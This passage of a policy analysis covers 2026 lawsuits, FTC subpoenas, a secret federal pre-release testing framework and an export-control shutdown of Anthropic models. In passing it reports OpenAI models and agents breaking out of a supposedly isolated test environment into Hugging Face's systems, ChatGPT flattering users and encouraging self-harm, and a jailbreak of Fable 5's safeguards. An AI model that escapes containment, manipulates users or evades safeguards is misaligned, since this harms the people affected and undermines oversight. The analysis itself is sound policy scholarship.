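| Defective design | A product less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or one whose risks outweigh its benefits | ChatGPT can suggest self-harm or violence in ordinary conversation |
| Public nuisance | Annoyance to the community or harm to public health | ChatGPT's combined effects endanger Floridians |

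The deception claim looks strongest because it depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, and internal documents can help prove both. Unfairness is harder to judge because a court would have to weigh rare but terrible injuries against ordinary benefits to the millions of Floridians who use ChatGPT. Florida can make its unfairness claim easier to prove by challenging particular choices, such as weak age checks, which may save OpenAI money and trouble without doing much for its users.

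The design claim could fail before a court considers any evidence of harm. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes OpenAI's defense in three private suits over the Florida State shooting. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. If Florida's courts accepted the first argument, the claims about defective design would probably fail, but the deception claim would survive because it also covers services.

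The claim about children's data relies on a federal privacy law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Florida cites violations of that law as evidence of an unfair practice under its own statute, and expressly disclaims any federal claim. The case still ended up in federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but it gives other states an example of how to use a federal standard and stay in their own courts.

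Florida's permanent demands include an end to the practices it calls unlawful, parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13, damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how a court counts. Florida says that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be

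*20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million*.

A 10 percent chance of paying $200 million amounts to an expected penalty of $20 million, which equals the savings from skipping a safety test in the earlier example. If the court instead counted 50 misleading advertisements as the violations, the maximum penalty would be only $500,000, half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

In late September, Uthmeier went much further and asked for a temporary injunction against new models until OpenAI adopted further safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the safeguards would come from third parties and that OpenAI would have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors.

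Under the request, a county judge would decide whether a California company may train its next model. California's SB 27 would give a similar power to a state office, under a law written for that purpose and with verifiers to check the facts. A judge has no technical staff and sees mainly the evidence the two sides present. An order about what OpenAI sells or tells consumers in Florida would be easier to defend on appeal.

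### Eight more states, then Texas

In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

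After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 Republican attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. In their August 4 letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the central charge is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter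 users and imitate human emotion so that people would depend on it, and of using children's data without proper consent.

The states treat several of OpenAI's safety measures as part of a façade, including its nonprofit status, its age ratings and a pledge, which they say it broke, to devote more computing power to safety research. A year earlier, Delaware and California had accepted the nonprofit's control as a safeguard. Both views could be right, because a legally useful structure can still mislead the public about how a company behaves.

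Consumer law fits the break-in less well, because Hugging Face, the victim, had not been sold a chatbot on false promises by OpenAI. The states link the break-in to consumer law by alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The link is legally possible but weak, because few people choose a chatbot for how its maker isolates cybersecurity tests.

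The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). There is no agreed test for this, so such an order could amount to an indefinite ban.

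OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It says it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." According to an Associated Press article in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the allegations may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections do not work as intended. The new version could weaken the case for a court order, which governs future conduct, but it would not excuse past violations.

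None of these suits has reached trial. The states' model is their litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined in 2023. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement shows that states can change a large company's products under laws that don't mention those products. But it took almost three years, long enough for many 13-year-old users to turn 16. Meta settled during a trial, so that trial produced no final judgment on whether it had broken the law. The new safety measures bound only Meta, so its rivals could keep features like the ones it had agreed to change.

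Texas sued OpenAI on October 23. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

### The FTC's subpoenas

Walker (2026) was the first to report a federal inquiry, on September 30, 2026, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to both companies, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios. Axios's source said each demand is more than 50 pages long and seeks documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations, which could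 give it evidence that the developers did not select.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively." Later in October, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told the company that people at other AI firms had received similar demands. Sworn testimony is valuable because documents may not show who knew about an incident or why managers let testing continue. A witness who lies under oath also risks prosecution.

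The commission can compel evidence more easily than it can punish. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so the expected fine in the deterrence model is zero for many first violations. Some specific rules, such as those on children's data, allow immediate fines. Many of the commission's cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to change its conduct without admitting it broke the law. Fines follow if the company then breaks the order.

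Anthropic said that this investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The officials who decide whom to investigate can thus burden a company before any court has found a violation, so it matters who controls those officials.

### A commission that answers to the president

Congress designed the FTC in 1914 to be somewhat independent of the White House. It has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without giving any of these reasons. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the stated reason, that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's priorities."

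On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissal was lawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove officials who use it. The Court counted issuing binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing for the United States as uses of that power. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent.

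One argument for the result is democratic accountability, since voters can hold a president responsible for what the FTC does but cannot vote out a commissioner. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the historical evidence was far less clear than the majority claimed and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling that day, should be an exception.

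Under the ruling, a president can push the FTC to open or drop an investigation of an AI developer, and can dismiss commissioners who refuse. This is a particular concern for Anthropic, because the administration was already in open conflict with it. The commission sent subpoenas to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies' models had broken into outside systems, so the subpoenas alone are not evidence of retaliation. Better evidence would be unequal treatment, such as a harsh order against one company and a quiet end to the inquiry into another that had done much the same.

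Courts are a stronger check on a president who uses the FTC to punish a company than on one who uses it to protect a company. Judges must enforce a disputed subpoena and uphold any order the company challenges, but a president can protect a company by having the investigation dropped, which leaves judges with nothing to review. In Madison's terms, the commissioners have lost much of their means of resisting the president, and anyone who values the job has a motive to comply.

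Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a supermajority that includes the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Either rule would restrain a president who wanted to misuse the agency, but could also block justified action against a company. The expert AI regulator that Wheeler and Baer propose would face the same problem, since the president could probably fire its leaders at will.

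### Many enforcers and their motives

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and voters elect most of them. If the White House stopped the FTC's inquiry, the states could continue their own cases, which is close to what Madison called "double security."

Simple arithmetic shows how much several courts can add. Suppose that each of the nine state courts hearing the Florida and October 14 suits has a 30 percent chance of ordering OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is

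*1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96 percent*.

One order might be enough, because OpenAI may not want a separate version of ChatGPT for a single state. Having several courts also increases the risk to a company that has done nothing wrong. If each court had a 10 percent chance of imposing a harmful order by mistake, the chance of at least one such order would be about 61 percent.

The nine cases are not independent. The eight states that sued in October use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. This saves small offices money and lets them take on a company they could not fight alone, but a weakness in the shared legal theory could defeat all eight suits.

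Politics also affects who sues whom. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which draws on the newsletter Platformer. But the bipartisan letter of 2025 suggests that Democrats share the concern about children, and the Democratic attorneys general of Delaware and California had already negotiated with OpenAI. The Texas suit raises a more specific doubt, because Elon Musk was helping to fund Paxton's US Senate campaign when Paxton filed it, and OpenAI is one of Musk's main competitors, as *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out.

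A politically convenient suit can still be right. Judges will decide Paxton's case mainly on the evidence about ChatGPT, which protects OpenAI from a baseless claim whatever his motives. But no court can make him bring the same claims against Musk's chatbot, Grok. Another state could bring those claims, which is the main advantage of having fifty attorneys general with different voters and donors.

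## The unpublished US framework for testing models before release

State attorneys general and the FTC usually act after a product has reached the public. In June 2026 the White House asked developers to let the federal government test their most capable models before anyone outside the company used them. Officials finished the rules for this testing in August and showed them to selected companies, but had not published them by early December.

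### From Mythos to an executive order

President Trump campaigned on repealing his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his administration at first took a mostly hands-off approach to the industry. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, changed that in April 2026. Instead of releasing it fully, Anthropic let a limited group of organizations use it to look for security flaws, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

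Officials disagreed about how to respond. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. An early draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. CIO Dive reported that Trump scrapped an earlier version, telling reporters it "could have been a blocker" to innovation. Some people involved still wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead secured a voluntary framework and a 30-day window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

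Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Section 3, which covers testing, gave officials 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both powers and objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake.

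The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay with those partners, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

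Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," but this statement applies only to Section 3. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue them for violating the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

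The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework existed. On June 12, an export-control order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, in a statement quoted in Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

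On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the next day. It had waited 13 days, though no public order required it to. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model the same month, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The Hugging Face break-in began within days of the broad launch. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the break-in, so a review triggered by a planned release would not have covered that model. The leaked contents of the framework suggest that this gap remains, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers of a finished model can see what the public will get, but by then the company may have used it in-house for months, and any serious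 flaw will be expensive to fix.

### Who was allowed to read the framework

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about its contents, the official said the White House would not share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

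Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the framework the next day. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" also attended, but Semafor later reported that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Attendees could not photograph or scan the document, according to Curi, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

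Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Curi reported that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean." Several officials, rather than a single office, carry out the review. Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. The final text contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

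Another leaked rule limits access to a model by "employees" during the 30 days. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this would be one of the few American rules that restrict in-house use. But the word could also mean government employees, because the order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access.

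The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a weakness, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, which could give officials time to prepare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. This delay helps only if someone uses it to fix the flaws that closed models have found.

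The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it. No official text had appeared by early December. The administration did publish a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It covers internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation.

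On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for that agreement. The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Outsiders can still check whether each company has hired an auditor on time, but they can't check whether companies follow the rules for pre-release testing without knowing what those rules require.

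### CAISI's role beside the NSA

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models in cooperation with their developers, often before release, and has published many of its findings. It cannot require companies to submit models.

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was still expected to test models internally and advise other agencies.

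The order does not mention CAISI. When officials develop the benchmark and the framework, they must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But the order does not require the NSA director to consult NIST about the threshold.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published research also helps companies and outside testers. He cited CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had warned businesses away from unsafe products.

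Some assessments still came out despite the pause. In July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's list of publications also includes an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, published two weeks after the order. Both are open-weight models, which the framework excludes. These reports help American businesses choose software, but they do not show whether the government has found dangers in American models.

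The NSA knows how real attackers work and can use secret intelligence to design its tests. CAISI can discuss its methods with outside researchers, who may find mistakes in them. CAISI would be more useful running its own tests than repeating the NSA's classified benchmark, because separate tests are less likely to miss the same problems.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using government-funded technical research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as the second tester instead. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers. But many work under contract to the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

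### Five questions for the framework

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle. She argues that a fair review has known rules, and that without them the outcome is left to officials' discretion. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the process.

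| Question | What outsiders know | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The threshold is secret, and the leaked definition is vague | Public categories of dangerous capability and a stated standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; the rules for starting and extending the period are unknown | A fixed maximum, then release by default |
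| Who gets early access? | About 100 organizations had access in August; nobody has published the criteria | Public criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | No known procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No known duty to report | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

On the first question, De Mooy points to export controls. For decades the government published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so companies knew which products needed review, but it kept its assessment methods classified. A similar limit for AI could be based on computing power or simple capability tests. De Mooy would use it only to screen models for closer examination, because developers can stay under a computing threshold or add dangerous abilities after the main training.

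Release by default would protect developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss its deadline and let a dangerous model through. De Mooy would let the government keep restricting a model if it named the legal power it was using and gave its reasons. This requires a suitable legal power, and Congress has not passed a law designed for this purpose.

The lack of an appeal is the most serious defect for a developer. The EU AI Act lets a company respond before it is fined and challenge the fine in court afterwards. An American developer that disagrees with the NSA may not even learn which test its model failed.

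De Mooy also notes that testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, agents worked together, and a benchmark that gave a single agent a single task would probably not have revealed that behavior.

### The case for secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train a model to do badly on it, and foreign intelligence services could learn from the test which attacks the United States fears most. Developers also may not volunteer their models unless they know the government will protect their trade secrets.

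The administration also acted quickly, issuing an order within about two months of the Mythos announcement and finishing the framework 60 days later, while Congress had passed no law on pre-release testing. Officials can revise an informal arrangement as soon as models change, whereas a statute can be out of date before it takes effect.

These arguments justify a classified benchmark much better than an unpublished procedure. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts or who hears an appeal. The list of trusted partners is a harder case, because thieves could use it to find organizations with access to unreleased models. Officials could still publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners. Speed may explain why the first version was rough, but publishing a finished document takes very little time.

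Secrecy also makes abuse easier to hide. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who thought testing made sense but feared that an administration could "use security as a pretense" to block a model for political reasons. Conner imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

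### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. He concedes that no single step amounts to one. But within four weeks, the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, asked OpenAI to restrict a launch and then cleared that launch. Conner argues that no developer who had seen what happened to Anthropic could treat a government request as optional. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk had already shown the industry what could happen to a company that refused.

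Critics on the right have made the same charge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's rules.

The deterrence model shows how a voluntary request can work like an order. Suppose that a new model would earn $10 million a day and that complying delays its launch by 14 days, at a cost of $140 million. If the company refuses, the government may shut the model down. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and a shutdown of that length would cost this company $190 million. If *p* is the chance of a shutdown, a company that cares only about money will comply when

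*p × $190 million > $140 million*,

or when *p* is above about 74 percent. But no published rule limits how long a shutdown can last. If the company expects 60 days, the loss rises to $600 million, and it will comply at any chance above about 23 percent. Uncertainty about the rules therefore adds to the pressure. Even the shorter shutdown would cost 190 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

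The evidence for Conner's charge is stronger for June and July than for the period since. OpenAI waited for permission to launch GPT-5.6. But no developer is publicly known to have refused or failed a review under the August framework, so outsiders don't know what the government would do in either case. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main objection is that one president can make such decisions alone and in secret. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

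An open licensing system would give developers more protection in one respect, because a company could challenge a decision to refuse it a license. When a company agrees to a request, even out of fear, there may be nothing for a judge to review.

### Who gains from rules that few have read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios. The companies most able to shape the rules were therefore among the few that knew what was in them. This resembles the information capture that Wei and colleagues describe, although officials also had a practical reason to consult the firms whose models they would test.

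In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that companies that missed the briefing also face a difficult choice about whether to volunteer for a process they have not seen.

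The advantage to large companies is real but easy to exaggerate, because smaller developers with less advanced models will probably escape review altogether, which saves them time and money. Open-source developers fear that cautious customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Publishing the review criteria would help, since customers could see that a model had skipped review because it was open or less capable, not because it was unsafe.

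Trusted partners may gain more than small developers lose. A bank with early access to a powerful model can find and fix security flaws in its own systems before attackers get the same tool. A competing bank without access has no published way to apply for it.

### Attempts to obtain the text

Conner reports that several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. The administration does not have to answer letters from individual senators. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the support of its chair or majority, who may not want to embarrass a president of their own party. Conner has therefore called for hearings, in the next Congress if this one refuses. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned."

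The Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders demand records without help from Congress. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It is also seeking the names of the participants and the legal basis for the review. It has asked the court for a preliminary injunction because developers release new models so often that several more could go through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended. Josh Becker, the California state senator who later introduced SB 27, filed a declaration in support.

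The group does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold in its complaint, so its request is harder to refuse on national security grounds. The agencies may still try to withhold parts of the records as confidential business information.

The complaint also identifies a source of leverage for Congress. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse, now called GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The companies rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability for sharing it, and those protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A senior official admitted that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." Congress could make a long renewal conditional on seeing the rules for both the clearinghouse and model testing.

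## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models without a government license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and promised to cooperate on future models. The department never publicly explained the danger in any detail, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

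### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went to the public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them.

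Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic revoked that access. According to Lawfare, an official also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the new models and that the company had declined.

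Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was reportedly among the technology leaders who warned senior officials, even though Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, a position GeekWire called "potentially awkward".

On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours that day without agreement. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

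On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

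The order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It did not count lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a French citizen with a green card could have used Fable 5 in Ohio, but a French student on a visa could not have.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. An email address and a credit card do not prove nationality, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the student in Ohio. Lutnick had also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The only safe way to comply that evening was to turn both models off.

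*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that restricting foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The June 26 letter restored the access of Anthropic's foreign staff to Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5.

### The letter and its legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power over exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning civilian technology with military uses. Unlike earlier export laws, it has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through detailed regulations.

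The bureau usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it needs a license for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the Anthropic order.

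Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and expressly allows him to do so by informing a person that a license is required. But it covers only technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period.

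The second provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*), lets the bureau require a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence bodies of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Iran. Lutnick's order covered every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. If the government defended that scope by arguing that a Chinese or Russian agent can pose as a Canadian, the argument would justify a ban on all users better than a ban on foreigners, because an agent can also pose as an American.

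Under the same regulation, officials must presume that they will refuse a license. Applying for one was the only option in the June 12 letter, and an application would probably have failed. Anthropic got its models back online by persuading the department to withdraw the license requirement.

### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. Whether export law applies depends on what the government is trying to control, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

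| What the government might control | Who would lose access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who seek such answers | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the bureau has not treated remote use of software as an export |

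Lutnick's order controlled any use of the models. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export law if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when the order arrived.

The regulations treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the legal question for these users is whether Anthropic releases technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not. The bureau explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

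The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this. If they can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, then access to the model gives away part of the technology. The Harvard essay compares such access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules on release expressly exclude object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This is a good argument about how to read the existing rules, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless, or even that it is as laborious as reconstructing source code.

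The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology. Working attack code, for example, might qualify as information needed to use a cyberweapon. But this theory would not justify stopping a foreign user from asking for help with a spreadsheet, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Mayer Brown also notes that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

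In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Overall, the department had a strong legal basis for restricting foreign employees' access to the weights, but probably went beyond its powers in restricting ordinary users.

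### The case for acting fast

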